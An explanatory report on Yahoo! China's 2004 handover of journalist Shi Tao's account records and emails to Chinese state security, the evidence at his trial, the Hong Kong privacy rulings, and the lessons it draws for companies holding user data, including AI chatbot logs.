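# The Yahoo! China disclosures and whether AI companies can protect user data from governments

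## What did Yahoo! hand over about Shi Tao, and how was it used?

In April 2004, staff of Yahoo! China, the Chinese website of the American internet company Yahoo!, gave state security officers in Beijing the account records and some of the emails of a newspaper editor named Shi Tao. A year later, a Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison and listed data from Yahoo! among its evidence. Companies that run AI chatbots also store logs of their users' activity, including their conversations, so the case raises the question of whether such a company can withhold a user's logs when a government that can punish the company demands them.

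### The email and the order

Shi was 35 and headed the editorial department of *Contemporary Business News*, a newspaper in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. The fullest public account of his offence is the Changsha Intermediate People's Court's *Criminal Verdict* (2005). According to the verdict, a deputy editor gathered the paper's department heads at about 5 p.m. on 20 April 2004 and summarised aloud a top-secret notice from the central offices of the Communist Party and the government. He told them not to take notes, but Shi did, and continued after the deputy editor noticed and reminded him.

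The notice was about keeping order in the weeks before the fifteenth anniversary of the 4 June 1989 crackdown. Human Rights Watch's *Details of Shi Tao's case* lists the notice's main warnings: democracy activists would be busy around the date, the banned Falun Gong movement remained a threat, and protests were increasing. The notice instructed journalists to follow central policy and to report suspected contacts between activists and the press.

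At 11:32 that night, Shi was working alone in the office. He dialled into the internet and sent his notes from his Yahoo! China email account to Hong Zhesheng, who edited the website Democracy Forum from New York. He asked Hong to publish the text quickly and credit it to "198964", after the date of the crackdown. Hong's site published it the same day.

Nearly all the information about what happened next inside Yahoo! comes from the company itself. Roderick Woo, Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner, investigated the disclosure after Shi's representative complained to him. His report, *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider* (Woo, 2007), sets out the sequence of events that the American parent company gave him.

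Some time before 22 April, the State Security Bureau emailed Yahoo! China and demanded the user information for the account. Yahoo! China asked for a formal order, a form of legal process (the general term for subpoenas, court orders, search warrants and, in China, evidence-collection notices). On 22 April officers delivered one by hand. Yahoo! China's legal team examined it and decided that the company had to comply. The customer care team then retrieved the data from the user database, on servers in China. The lawyers checked the data against the wording of the order, approved it, and stamped the papers in their Beijing office with the seal of a related company, Yahoo! Holdings (Hong Kong) Ltd. (A company seal serves as a signature on Chinese business documents.) The bureau had the material "on or about" the same day. It later asked further questions, and the customer care team supplied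 more information under the same order. Yahoo! did not tell Woo what this additional information was.

Lawyers would call this compelled disclosure, in which a company hands over user data because a law or an official order requires it, under threat of a penalty. China could make that threat because it was a host state for Yahoo! A host state is one where a company operates, employs people or stores data, which lets the state enforce its demands.

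Woo had to take much of this on trust because the Hong Kong company declined to give him the order, the correspondence or the data he asked for. It said Chinese law might treat all of it as state secrets. Woo accepted that this fear was genuine and did not use his power to compel disclosure. Four months after his report, a copy of the order appeared on Boxun, an overseas Chinese-language news site. The Dui Hua Foundation, a San Francisco group that follows the cases of Chinese prisoners, translated the order and judged it authentic in *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007).

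The Beijing State Security Bureau's *Notice of Evidence Collection* (2004) is a few lines long. It matches Yahoo!'s account on the date, the legal basis (Article 45 of China's Criminal Procedure Law) and the stated offence, which was suspected illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities. It bears the bureau's seal but no judge's signature. Yahoo! is the only source for the rest of the sequence, including the informal first request, the company's insistence on paperwork and the lawyers' review. The company had every reason to want to look careful, but nothing that has come out since contradicts its account.

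With the order public, it became possible to set the demand beside what Yahoo! admitted giving:

| | What the bureau demanded | What Yahoo! told Woo it gave | Kind of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Registration information for the account | User registration information | Non-content |
| Logins | All login times and the matching IP addresses | IP log-in information | Non-content |
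| Emails | Relevant email content from 22 February 2004 onwards | "Certain email contents" | Content |

Content data is what a user wrote or received, which meant emails in this case and would mean prompts, replies and uploaded files for a chatbot. Non-content data is information about the account, such as the user's name, phone number, login times and IP addresses. An IP address is the number an internet provider assigns to a connected computer, and it is attached to whatever that computer sends. Many legal systems protect content more strictly than non-content data. Here the police requested both in one notice, and Yahoo! China supplied both.

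The words "relevant" and "certain" don't identify which emails were meant. Someone had to decide which of two months' emails related to a leak of state secrets, and neither the bureau nor Yahoo! has explained who did. The notice described the kind of case, so the Beijing office knew the general nature of the suspected crime even if it did not know the suspect's name, as Joshua Rosenzweig of the Dui Hua Foundation pointed out.

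### Why the court named a Hong Kong company

The court in Changsha attributed the account data to Yahoo! Holdings (Hong Kong) Ltd. For a while, this caused separate alarm in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system and privacy law, over whether a Hong Kong company had been passing user records across the border.

The structure of Yahoo!'s Chinese business explains this. "Yahoo! China" was only a website. Yahoo! Inc., in California, owned the Hong Kong company outright, partly through a holding subsidiary. The Hong Kong company owned both the website and Beijing Yahoo! Consulting and Service Company, which provided the technical services. A content website needs a state licence, and under a February 2003 agreement the Hong Kong company operated on the licence of an outside Chinese firm, Peking University Founder Group.

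Hong Kong staff had little to do with the Chinese site day to day. The company told Woo that one team in Hong Kong ran the Hong Kong site and another in Beijing ran the Chinese one, under direction from California. The Chinese site's lawyers reported to head office through Yahoo!'s regional and international general counsels. Staff in Hong Kong showed him that when they tried to open a Yahoo! China account, a message appeared denying them permission.

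But the bureau had addressed its notice to the "Beijing Representative Office" of the Hong Kong company, and the lawyers in Beijing had put the Hong Kong company's seal on the reply. This is probably why the Hong Kong company's name appears in the verdict. Woo found no evidence that anybody had collected, stored or disclosed the data in Hong Kong.

Woo held that Chinese law had left the Hong Kong company with no real control over the disclosure. Shi appealed, and in *Shi Tao v Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data* (2007) the Administrative Appeals Board disagreed with Woo on this point but dismissed the appeal on other grounds. The Board reasoned that the Beijing team had acted for the Hong Kong company, and that a firm compelled to give up data still controls that data both before and after it does so.

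A company's ability to keep information from a government depends less on the chain of ownership than on what officials can physically or legally reach. Anything a state can reach to enforce a demand is a point of leverage, and four of these matter for user data.

- A licence or subsidiary, which the state can revoke, fine or close. Yahoo! had a subsidiary in Beijing and depended on a licence that the Chinese government had issued to a Chinese firm.
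- Staff, whom the state can question, detain or prosecute. The lawyers who approved the disclosure and the customer care workers who retrieved the data were part of the Beijing operation.
- Servers, which the state can seize or search. The database was in China.
- Decryption keys, without which stored data is unreadable. Nothing in the record of the case mentions encryption, but customer care staff pulled up readable emails on or about the day the order arrived. If any keys protected those emails, the Beijing office could use them.

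So China held all four. Yahoo!'s general counsel told Woo that local subsidiaries handled law enforcement requests as standard procedure, and that head office did not hear the specifics. This weakened the company's position further, because the people who had to decide whether to resist the State Security Bureau were the ones the Bureau could most easily arrest.

The records of the disclosure also stayed in China. When the Chinese company Alibaba took over Yahoo! China in October 2005, it took over the files on Shi's case too.

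### Did Yahoo!'s data put Shi in prison?

State security police took Shi from his home in Taiyuan, in the northern province of Shanxi, on 24 November 2004, seven months after Yahoo! China answered the order, and brought him back to Changsha. The court tried him on 11 March 2005 in a closed session that lasted two hours, according to the working paper *Shi Tao, Yahoo!, and the lessons for corporate social responsibility* (MacKinnon, 2007). On 27 April it sentenced him to ten years in prison and a further two years' loss of political rights.

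Some sources give other dates for the sentence. China's state news agency dated it 30 April, according to *Chinese Authorities Sentence Journalist to 10 Years in Prison* (2005) by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body. The Administrative Appeals Board's decision begins by dating the conviction to October 2005, but this is clearly a mistake, because two paragraphs later it quotes the verdict with the April date. Hong Kong newspapers took up the story in October, after the higher court in Hunan had rejected Shi's appeal on 2 June.

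Yahoo!'s role became public on 6 September 2005, when the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders published Dui Hua's translation of the verdict. In a statement circulated by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, Reporters Without Borders wrote that Yahoo! had supplied details that "helped to identify and convict him". Most later accounts repeat some version of this, but the evidence that the details helped identify Shi differs from the evidence that they helped convict him.

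In convicting Shi, the Changsha Intermediate People's Court listed twelve items of evidence, one of which was Yahoo!'s data. The court also had the email itself and two notebooks. One, which Shi's wife had given to state security officers on 6 December, contained his notes on the secret notice, and the other contained Hong's email address. Other evidence included an envelope and a cheque from Hong in payment for a manuscript, testimony from colleagues that they had seen Shi taking notes and that he had worked the night shift, and Shi's full confession. Neither Shi nor his lawyer disputed the facts at trial; they argued only about how serious the offence was.

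With all that evidence, the court did not need a login record. The confession deserves some suspicion, because the proceedings were closed and because of how the authorities treated Shi's original lawyer, Guo Guoting. CECC's *Appeals Court Upholds 10-Year Sentence for Journalist Shi Tao* (2005) reported that they revoked Guo's licence in February 2005 and put him under house arrest in mid-March. On appeal, Shi claimed that he had not known the notice was classified and that the police had broken procedure when they arrested him, but he never denied sending the email.

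However, officers obtained the notebook from his home and his confession only after detaining him. The more interesting question is therefore whether Yahoo! led the police to Shi in the first place.

Yahoo! answered that it could hardly have done so, because Shi had registered under another name and Yahoo! China did not know who he was. The Administrative Appeals Board took a similar view. As far as the Board could tell, the records pointed to a computer at a business address, with a date and time, and it was not reasonably practicable to identify Shi from them.

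Albert Ho, who argued Shi's side, thought this unrealistic. The text of the decision on the Commissioner's website, *Administrative Appeal No. 16 of 2007* (2007), records his argument that the records, taken together, were a key to further investigation, and that it would not have been hard to find out who was using that computer at that hour. The Board was deciding whether the records counted as Shi's "personal data" under Hong Kong law, and it put the burden of proof on him. Ho's account of how an investigation works is more convincing. The Chinese court found that one person was in the newsroom at 11:32 that night, so an officer with the address and the time needed only the staff rota to identify him. The leaked notes also narrowed the list of suspects, since only a handful of people at the paper had heard the deputy editor's summary.

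The court credits the Hong Kong company with information linking the IP address to a telephone number and street address at the newspaper, and the separate translation in CECC's *Changsha Intermediate People's Court's Written Judgment in the Shi Tao State Secrets* (2005) gives the same account. Yet the standard Yahoo! China registration form, as Woo described it, had no field for a telephone number or street address. An email company sees the IP address from which a user logs in, while the internet provider knows which phone line was using a dial-up address at a given minute. It seems likely that the police got the IP address from Yahoo! and asked the provider about it, and that the court then attributed the combined result to Yahoo!. If so, Yahoo! contributed less than the verdict implies, but its contribution was still necessary to this part of the evidence because the police needed the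 IP address to identify the phone line.

The emails may have mattered more than any of this. Two months of emails can easily reveal a person's name, whatever he typed into the registration form, and Shi and Hong had known each other since 2001. Neither Woo nor the Board saw the emails that Yahoo! China handed over. The court had a copy of the 20 April message but did not state where it came from. The order covered that date, so Yahoo! is an obvious possible source, but officers could also have found the message on Shi's computer or intercepted it on its way to New York.

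Yahoo!'s response to the order, however, did not lead the State Security Bureau to the account, a fact that gets little attention. The bureau already had the address, which it named in its notice of 22 April and, according to Yahoo!, in the email that came before. Shi had sent his notes late on the evening of 20 April, and the version online bore only the pseudonym. Either the bureau traced the leak to an email account in little more than a day, or it was already watching that account, or Hong's, for some other reason. The bureau demanded emails going back to 22 February, which would fit a longer-running interest but could just as well be routine.

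The court recorded that Shi's employment at the paper ended on 22 April, the day of the order. If his editors dismissed him over the leak, someone had identified him almost immediately, with or without Yahoo!'s data. He may also have left for his own reasons. If Yahoo!'s data did give the police his name in April, it is hard to see why they waited until November to detain him. No public document explains his departure or the timing of his detention.

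Only a limited version of the original accusation holds up. Yahoo! gave the police a link between a pseudonymous account and a login at a particular second, and probably gave them emails containing more information. This would have been enough to identify Shi if the police had not already done so. Only the State Security Bureau could confirm whether they had.

### The three earlier prisoners

Yahoo!'s Beijing office had dealt with political cases before the order for Shi's account arrived. Between February and April 2006, campaigners and a Chinese writer publicised court papers from three of these cases. The three defendants, all men, had been sentenced in 2003.

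Wang Xiaoning, of Beijing, wrote and edited online journals that called for a multiparty system, and sent them to hundreds of addresses. Human Rights Watch's *Details of Wang Xiaoning's case* describes his as the first known political case in which a Yahoo! subsidiary gave the Chinese authorities information on a defendant. His case is also the most clearly documented of the three. According to Dui Hua Foundation's *More Evidence Emerges on Yahoo's Role in Chinese Internet Cases* (2007), state security officers served notices on Yahoo!'s Beijing office in April and August 2002, both naming inciting subversion as the suspected crime. In April the officers asked for information on an account with Yahoo! Groups, a mailing-list service, and for the registration and login records of two email addresses. In August they asked for the records and messages of another address, and the office appears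 to have supplied everything that same day. Police detained Wang on 1 September 2002, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison on 12 September 2003.

It is again unclear how much Yahoo!'s data mattered. In its *Criminal Verdict* (2003), the Beijing Municipal First Intermediate People's Court credited the Hong Kong company only with confirming that two addresses were registered with Yahoo! China and that one of them had set up the group. The Dui Hua Foundation holds that the prosecution also used emails that Yahoo! had supplied. This may well be true, but the judges attributed the copies of Wang's emails to the security bureau's own work and did not mention Yahoo! as a source. They also cited 46 pages of his correspondence with an exiled party leader, which the bureau had "searched and obtained" from July 2001 to February 2002. If those dates refer to when the bureau collected the letters,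 it was reading his mail months before the first known notice to Yahoo!. Wang had also signed some of his articles with his real name, and his home computer held nearly everything he had written.

Li Zhi, a local government employee in Sichuan province, was sentenced to eight years in prison for subversion on 10 December 2003. The court found that he had used email to join and recruit for the outlawed China Democracy Party. Human Rights Watch's *Details of Li Zhi's case* reports that both Yahoo! Holdings (Hong Kong) and its Chinese competitor Sina confirmed him as the registered owner of the accounts. Li's lawyer maintained that Yahoo! had also provided emails, although the prosecution did not present them at trial. On appeal, the defence cited signs that a suspected police informer Li had befriended online might have been using his accounts. The higher court upheld the sentence with little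 comment.

The case of Jiang Lijun also involved a suspected informer, and the evidence against Yahoo! is weakest here. Jiang worked for a heating company in the north-eastern province of Liaoning. A Beijing court sentenced him to four years for subversion, on the claim that he had planned a political party and a bomb threat. Yahoo! Holdings (Hong Kong) confirmed that he shared an email account with an acquaintance, Li Yibing. Police found a political declaration in the account's drafts folder, but the court did not specify how they got access. In a statement preserved in Newswatch's *Yahoo! implicated in third cyber-dissident trial* (2006), Reporters Without Borders conceded that Li could have given them the password. Li disappeared from view after the police released him, and at least one member of the group came to think he had been working for the police. MacKinnon thought Yahoo! had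 probably handed over emails in this case because it had done so in Wang's, but that is a guess. The sources also disagree on the date of the sentence, which Reporters Without Borders gives as 18 November 2003 and Human Rights Watch and MacKinnon give as 28 November.

Jiang completed his sentence and left prison in November 2006. Li Zhi's sentence ran to August 2011 and Wang's to August 2012. Shi served part of his time in Chishan Prison in Hunan and part in Yinchuan, in the Ningxia region where he was born. According to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Shi Tao (师涛)*, the authorities released him on 23 August 2013, fifteen months early.

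## Did Yahoo! break a promise, and could it have refused?

Yahoo! China never promised to keep its users' emails from the police. Users had to accept terms of service to open an account, and MacKinnon lists some of the conduct they agreed to avoid: "damaging public security, revealing state secrets, subverting state power, damaging national unity". They also acknowledged that the company would disclose their information if the law required it, and the privacy policy contained a similar clause. Woo summarised the two documents as saying that Yahoo! would share personal information in response to subpoenas, court orders and legal process, and would follow Chinese law on what to keep and what to disclose.

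The exact wording Shi accepted is uncertain. Yahoo! would not give Woo the registration record, so Woo worked from the standard documents on the website. At the appeal, the parties disputed whether a version of the terms from 2000 or a more detailed one from 2007 should apply. The Administrative Appeals Board thought the choice made little difference, because both versions authorised disclosure "in accordance with legal procedure".

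Woo also noted that Yahoo! Mail put the sender's IP address in the header (the routing information) of every outgoing email. If it did so in 2004, police who had a full copy of Shi's email, for example from intercepting it, did not need Yahoo! to give them the IP address.

### Two readings of the promise

On a strict reading, Yahoo! kept its word, because its promise of privacy never covered police demands. MacKinnon (2005) took this view in *Yahoo! helps Chinese cops* the day after the story broke, writing that the terms made clear that Yahoo! did not intend to protect people's communications from their governments. She advised anyone worried about getting into trouble to avoid online services whose parent company had a business presence in China.

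Amnesty International's *Undermining freedom of expression in China* (2006) quotes Yahoo!'s public claims that it would "respect the privacy of our customers", understood the need to keep their data secure, and believed in "winning with integrity". Amnesty concluded that Yahoo!, Microsoft and Google had all broken promises to customers, employees and investors when faced with business opportunities and Chinese pressure.

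The strict reading is stronger as a matter of contract, because the terms described what would happen when an officer arrived with an order, and a general statement about integrity doesn't. But the phrase "legal process" was less informative than it looked, because someone who reads it next to "subpoenas" and "court orders" will probably imagine a judge. Yahoo!'s co-founder Jerry Yang also spoke of a court order when he described the procedure at a conference in Hangzhou on 10 September 2005, four days after the disclosure became public. According to *Liu Xiaobo's letter to Yahoo!* (Liu, 2005), an open letter to Yang from a Beijing writer who was a friend of Shi's, Yang said that the company gave information when it received "the proper documentation in a court order".

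The State Security Bureau, not a court, had issued the order for Shi's account. Yahoo! told Woo that it would release the content of emails in Hong Kong only if a Hong Kong court issued a search warrant. Yahoo!'s promise to respect "legal process" therefore gave a user in Changsha much less protection than a user in Hong Kong, and the user in Changsha could not have learned this from the passages of the terms that Woo and the Board quoted.

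In August 2002 Yahoo! also signed the Public Pledge on Self-discipline for the Chinese Internet Industry, drawn up by an industry association under the Ministry of Information Industry. Signatories promised not to produce, post or spread information that might endanger state security. Human rights groups objected that no law required Yahoo! to sign, and the company's lawyers replied that the pledge added nothing to existing law. The pledge covered publishing, so it did not oblige Yahoo! to hand over anyone's emails. Human Rights Watch (2002) nevertheless urged the company to declare that it would stop doing business in China if it could stay only by being complicit in censorship.

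MacKinnon thinks that Shi and others may have had a false sense of security because they trusted an American brand and didn't know that their data was in China. She admits that nobody can confirm this without asking Shi, and that some critics of the Chinese government understand the risk and take it anyway. Shi's actions could support either view. He had registered under another name and asked Hong to publish the notes under a pseudonym, so he presumably expected someone to look for the source. Yet he logged in from his own newsroom, which seems an odd choice for someone who thought the police could obtain his login records.

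Even a user who read the terms closely would have learned only that Chinese law applied, not where the servers were. Human Rights Watch's *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China* established their location through independent tests and confirmation from Yahoo! executives. After the case became public, Liu gave up his two Yahoo! accounts. When someone on a Chinese blog asked whether readers most trusted Yahoo!'s Chinese email, Gmail or Hotmail, several cited privacy concerns about Yahoo!. This anecdotal evidence suggests that some users would have chosen differently if they had known what Yahoo! knew. The fairest complaint about the promise is therefore that Yahoo! left out the information users needed to judge it.

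### Was Yahoo! obliged to comply?

Woo consulted two experts on Chinese law, and his report sets out the rules that he and they thought relevant.

| Rule | What it required | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal Procedure Law, Article 45 | Organisations and individuals must give truthful evidence to courts, prosecutors and public security organs | Investigation of anyone who falsifies, conceals or destroys evidence |
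| State Security Law, Article 18 | Citizens and organisations must give relevant information to a state security organ that is gathering evidence, and may not refuse | None given in the article |
| Criminal Law, Article 277 | Nobody may intentionally obstruct state security officers, even without violence, where this has serious consequences | Up to three years in prison, or detention, public surveillance or a fine |
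| Regulation on Telecommunications, Articles 57, 62 and 78 | Nobody may transmit content that harms state security or secrecy, and operators must stop and report it | Loss of the operating licence in serious cases |
| Measures for the Administration of Internet Email Services, Articles 18 and 25 | Email providers must actively cooperate with official investigations | A warning and a fine of up to 10,000 yuan |

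The order for Shi's account cited only Article 45 of the Criminal Procedure Law. The experts advised that an order with the bureau's signature or seal met the legal requirements, and that anyone who received one had a duty to answer truthfully. Article 18 of the State Security Law expressly ruled out refusal.

The threat of prison came from Article 277, but the experts disagreed about whether it covered a refusal to provide evidence. One view was that it did not, and that the article punished interference with public order. The other was that refusing to provide evidence was itself a form of non-violent obstruction. Yahoo!'s own Chinese lawyers had advised only that refusal "might be deemed obstruction". The article also required serious consequences, which a prosecutor would presumably have had to show.

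The telecommunications rules governed the content that a service carried, so they did not directly require anyone to answer a police order. But they let the government close the website by revoking the licence that Yahoo! borrowed from Peking University Founder Group. The email measures covered investigations, but Woo did not say when they took effect, so they may not have applied in April 2004.

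Woo concluded that Yahoo! was legally obliged to disclose and that refusal might have led to both criminal and administrative penalties. He did not settle the argument over Article 277, but thought it enough that the company had a "genuine penal apprehension", a real fear of prosecution. This standard is sensible for judging employees who had to decide at the time, but it does not establish what a Chinese court would have done to them.

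Albert Ho, arguing for Shi, told the Board that Yahoo! could have hired Chinese lawyers to contest the order's legality, and could also have asked a Chinese court whether the bureau had enough material to show a breach of the secrecy laws. Yahoo! had earlier written, in a letter of 1 August 2006 published by Human Rights Watch (2006), that it knew of no process for appealing against a proper demand in China. It refused demands that were not in writing, on official letterhead and under an official seal, or that did not come from authorised officers.

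So Yahoo! could object to the form of a demand but not, in its view, to the substance. The Board's summary of Ho's argument includes no example of a Chinese court hearing the kind of challenge he proposed. Such a challenge would probably have failed, because Chinese courts, according to Human Rights Watch, have a record of acting as an arm of the government and the Communist Party. It might have gained time, but Yahoo! handed over the data on or about the day the order arrived. MacKinnon, who criticised the company for years, found no convincing evidence that its staff in China could have refused without risking serious consequences for themselves and the business.

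### What did the Hong Kong authorities decide?

Shi complained under Hong Kong's privacy law, the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, which allows a company to use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected the data, or a directly related purpose, unless the person has given express and voluntary consent. Disclosure counts as use. Woo decided against Shi on the first issue, whether the disclosure involved personal data. He could have stopped there, but he considered the remaining issues because of public concern about the case. The Board did the same when Shi appealed on four grounds.

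Information is personal data only if it relates to a living individual and it is reasonably practicable to identify that individual from it. Woo reasoned that an IP address is information about a computer and reveals neither the computer's exact location nor its user. An IP address can be part of someone's personal data when combined with identifying details, but the details in the verdict were a newspaper's telephone number and address. The Board agreed, so Shi's first ground failed. Ho had cited *Cinepoly*, a Hong Kong case in which music companies sought the names behind IP addresses used to share songs. The Board distinguished it because the internet providers in that case held verified names and identity card numbers, whereas a Yahoo! user could register under an invented name.

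Woo did not have the registration record or the emails, so he held only that nobody had proved the disclosure of Shi's personal data.

The Ordinance applies to a "data user", meaning anyone who controls the collection, holding, processing or use of data. Woo found that the Hong Kong company would ordinarily qualify, because it owned the website and its contracts with users governed the accounts, but that Chinese law had removed this control. The Board rejected Woo's view that control had been removed, so Shi won on his second ground. "Clearly Beijing Yahoo! chose to disclose the information", the Board wrote, even though the company did so to comply with local law.

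**Territorial reach.** Woo held that the Ordinance did not cover the disclosure, because Shi was not in Hong Kong and all the handling of his data had taken place in mainland China. (According to MacKinnon's paper, Woo found that data had been transferred from Hong Kong. He found no such transfer, and the sentence seems to be missing a "not".) On the third ground, the Board rejected Ho's reading of the section he relied on. But it held that the Ordinance applied, because it had already decided that the company exercised control "in or from Hong Kong". It left open how far the law might reach in other cases.

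**Consent.** Woo thought it "beyond doubt" that Shi had not consented to the disclosure, but he excused the company because obeying a legal duty to disclose data was consistent with the purpose of collecting it. By contrast, the Board did not accept that the parties had intended the data to be disclosed to prosecutors, but it held that Shi had consented to this by accepting the terms and the privacy policy, so his fourth ground failed.

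Woo's view of consent is more persuasive than the Board's. The Ordinance requires consent to be express and voluntary, and a click on standard terms is weak evidence that a journalist agreed to let state security officers read his emails. The Board concluded in a single sentence that Shi had consented, and did not discuss whether he had read or understood the terms.

**The crime exemption.** The Ordinance exempts a company from its limits on use when the company needs to disclose data to help detect crime. Yahoo! argued that the exemption covered crimes under foreign law. Woo disagreed, drawing on Hong Kong's rules for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one government asks another to use its own legal powers to obtain evidence. Hong Kong must refuse such a request if the conduct would not be an offence there. What Shi did was not a crime in Hong Kong, so the exemption could not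 have helped Yahoo!, and the Board accepted this. Woo warned that a company that controlled data in Hong Kong and voluntarily gave it to foreign police would do so "at its own peril" if the conduct under investigation was legal in Hong Kong.

Yahoo! therefore won in Hong Kong, although it lost the arguments over control, territorial reach and the crime exemption.

### How secrecy law limited the investigation

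China's State Secrets Law made it especially hard for Shi to prove his case. The company refused to give Woo the order and the data, relying on advice from its Chinese lawyers. They said that anything government agencies needed for a criminal investigation was a state secret, and that a company had to treat an item as one if it was in doubt.

Woo's two experts disagreed on whether everything a company gave the bureau for an investigation would count as a state secret. But both thought that evidence from a secrets trial could remain secret after the trial, and that disclosing it would bring serious punishment. As an example, Woo cited Article 111 of the Criminal Law, under which the Changsha court had convicted Shi. It sets a sentence of five to ten years for supplying state secrets abroad. A lawyer in Beijing who sent the order to a regulator in Hong Kong had reason to fear a similar charge.

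As a result, the party with the evidence could not safely produce it, and Shi, who had the burden of proof, was in prison. Woo repeatedly asked Shi's representative for the registration details but received nothing further. The order later appeared online, but the registration record and the emails, which would have helped Shi's case far more, never became public.

### What else could Yahoo! have done?

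Even if Yahoo! had to obey the order, it may still have behaved badly. In *Googling Freedom*, Chander (2011) observed that many people had accused American internet companies of betraying their obligations to people in China, but no one had explained why the companies had such obligations. He argued that information services have a special responsibility to people who are not free. An email account benefits both the user and the company in a free society, but using one in an unfree society can become an offence punished by years of hard labour.

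MacKinnon sorts the proposals for what Yahoo! should have done into three groups. Yahoo! could have complied in ordinary criminal cases but refused in political ones, kept its email servers out of China, or told users much more clearly where their data was and who might obtain it.

#### Refusing political cases

Yahoo! maintained that it could not tell political cases from ordinary criminal ones. In its letter to Human Rights Watch, it pointed out that the Chinese authorities used the same laws to demand information about murders and kidnappings as about political crimes. It also claimed to have had "no information about the nature of the investigation" into Shi, but the order named the suspected offence. The notices in Wang Xiaoning's case were clearer, because they cited "inciting subversion", which is hard to mistake for an ordinary crime. A state secrets charge is more ambiguous because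 it could describe real espionage. MacKinnon also doubts that technology workers with no training in law or human rights should decide which crimes are valid. But lawyers reviewed the order for Shi's account, and they could at least have recognised that the case might be political.

The risk of punishment was the greater obstacle. MacKinnon thinks that a policy of refusing political cases would have meant leaving China, because the authorities had no record of tolerating civil disobedience by companies. Liu argued instead that China could not risk punishing a company as well known as Yahoo! for refusing, because the Communist Party's hold on power depended on economic growth, which depended on foreign investment.

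In his letter, Liu mistakenly inferred from the verdict that the Hong Kong company had held the data and could have ignored the Chinese police. His argument about investment doesn't depend on this mistake, but it overlooks what could have happened to Yahoo!'s staff. The government could have punished Yahoo! without expelling it, by arresting one lawyer or customer care worker in Beijing. Yang said in Hangzhou that he would not put his staff at risk. Liu dismissed this as "sheer chicanery" and accused him of caring more about profit, but the danger to staff was real whatever Yang's motives were.

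Amnesty asked for less than outright refusal. It wanted companies to exhaust every judicial remedy and appeal, in China and internationally, before complying with an order that affected human rights, and to tell the government that they objected on principle. If Yahoo! was right that no appeal existed, the first demand would have achieved little inside China. The second was possible, at least in general terms. Yahoo! wrote in 2006 that it had told the Chinese government it condemned the punishment of free expression, though that is different from objecting to a particular order before complying with it.

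Yahoo! could also have left China. The Chinese blogger Zhao Jing, who wrote as Michael Anti, called a company that gave up users' information "unforgivable" and thought China's internet users would be better off without it. Yahoo!'s chief executive, Terry Semel, replied to such criticism that even a compromised service did more for Chinese people than no service. Amnesty was unconvinced because the internet had been established in China for over a decade and would keep growing with or without foreign companies. But this also weakens the case for leaving, because users who moved to a Chinese provider would have been no safer. In Li Zhi's case, the Chinese provider Sina had also confirmed his account details to the authorities.

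#### Keeping the data out of China

Human Rights Watch regarded keeping user data out of China as the first step towards respecting human rights there. It thought a company with user data on Chinese servers probably could not avoid taking part in political repression, whether or not it meant to. Human Rights Watch (2006) also called on the United States, the European Union and others to pass laws that would stop companies from storing personal user data in China.

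Jack Ma, the head of Alibaba, which had taken over Yahoo! China, said that moving the data overseas made no sense because a company would still have to comply with government demands in cases of terrorism or national security. Human Rights Watch answered that governments define national security very differently, and that many other countries have independent courts. Ma was right that storing data abroad does not put a company beyond all demands, but it can change which government's law decides whether the company must comply.

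Of the three proposals, this one would have made the most difference on 22 April 2004, provided that staff in Beijing could not open the accounts. Yahoo! knew how to block their access, because it had already blocked its Hong Kong staff from opening Yahoo! China accounts. The government could still have threatened the Beijing employees to put pressure on managers in California. But the employees could not have retrieved the emails themselves, and the managers, who were beyond the reach of the Chinese police, would have had to make the decision.

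Yahoo! chose where to keep the data years before it received the order for Shi's account. In a post excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner clears Yahoo! HK in Shi Tao case*, MacKinnon argued that when Yahoo! decided to host email in China, it either did not care or did not consider that it would become complicit in abuses. Google and Microsoft, which entered the market later, kept their email services off Chinese servers. Yahoo! had less experience to learn from when it launched its Chinese site in 1999. By April 2002, though, its Beijing office was receiving demands in a subversion case, which left two years to reconsider before the order for Shi's account. Head office did not hear the details of such demands, which may explain why nothing changed, but Yahoo! was responsible for that arrangement.

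#### Warning users

MacKinnon argues that a company in Yahoo!'s position should tell users plainly that Chinese police can obtain their data and that the police apply the Chinese definition of a crime. Such a warning would have cost far less than moving the servers, would not have required anyone to defy an order, and might have led Shi to choose another service. It would not have helped users who missed it or had no better option, and a company could use it against its users. The Board treated Shi's acceptance of the existing terms as consent, and a more explicit notice would have strengthened that argument.

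In July 2006, Human Rights Watch asked Yahoo! what it was doing, together with Alibaba, to help users understand that they could go to jail for sending political information through its Chinese email service. In its reply, Yahoo! described its values, its legal procedures and its talks with other companies, but mentioned no plan to warn email users.

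## What did the disclosure cost Yahoo!, and what changed as a result?

Yahoo! explained the case to Congress before Human Rights Watch sent its questions in July 2006, and got an important fact wrong. By the end of 2007 it had apologised to Shi's mother, agreed to pay $23.7 million and joined talks on a code of conduct for the industry. But Yahoo! had announced the sale of its Chinese business in the summer of 2005, shortly before its part in the case became public, so almost all of the pressure fell on a company that no longer ran the email service.

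### What Yahoo! told Congress

Michael Callahan, Yahoo!'s general counsel, testified under oath to two House subcommittees on 15 February 2006. He raised Shi's case in his opening statement. He said that when Yahoo! China had to hand over the data, it did not know who the user was and had "no information" about "the nature of the investigation".

Yahoo! may well not have known who the user was, since the order gave an email address and no name. But its claim that it didn't know the nature of the investigation was false, because the order described a case of "suspected illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities".

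After the Dui Hua Foundation published its translation of the order in 2007, the committee called Callahan back for a hearing on 6 November, along with Jerry Yang, who had become chief executive that June (transcript in House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress*, 2008). Callahan said nobody had told him that the order mentioned state secrets. Almost a dozen people had prepared him for the first hearing, and one of them had a copy of the order, but he never asked to see it. In October 2006, he learned about the mention of state secrets from a draft of Yahoo!'s reply to Woo's inquiry in Hong Kong. He then signed a sworn statement to Woo that included this fact, but said it did not occur to him to tell Congress.

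This is believable but incomplete, and the committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, said that no one was accusing Callahan of perjury. But according to another member, Gene Green, Callahan had told his staff to stop denying that Yahoo! knew what the investigation was about. So he understood that the old account was wrong, but he did not correct his sworn testimony. Lantos called the company's conduct "inexcusably negligent behavior at best".

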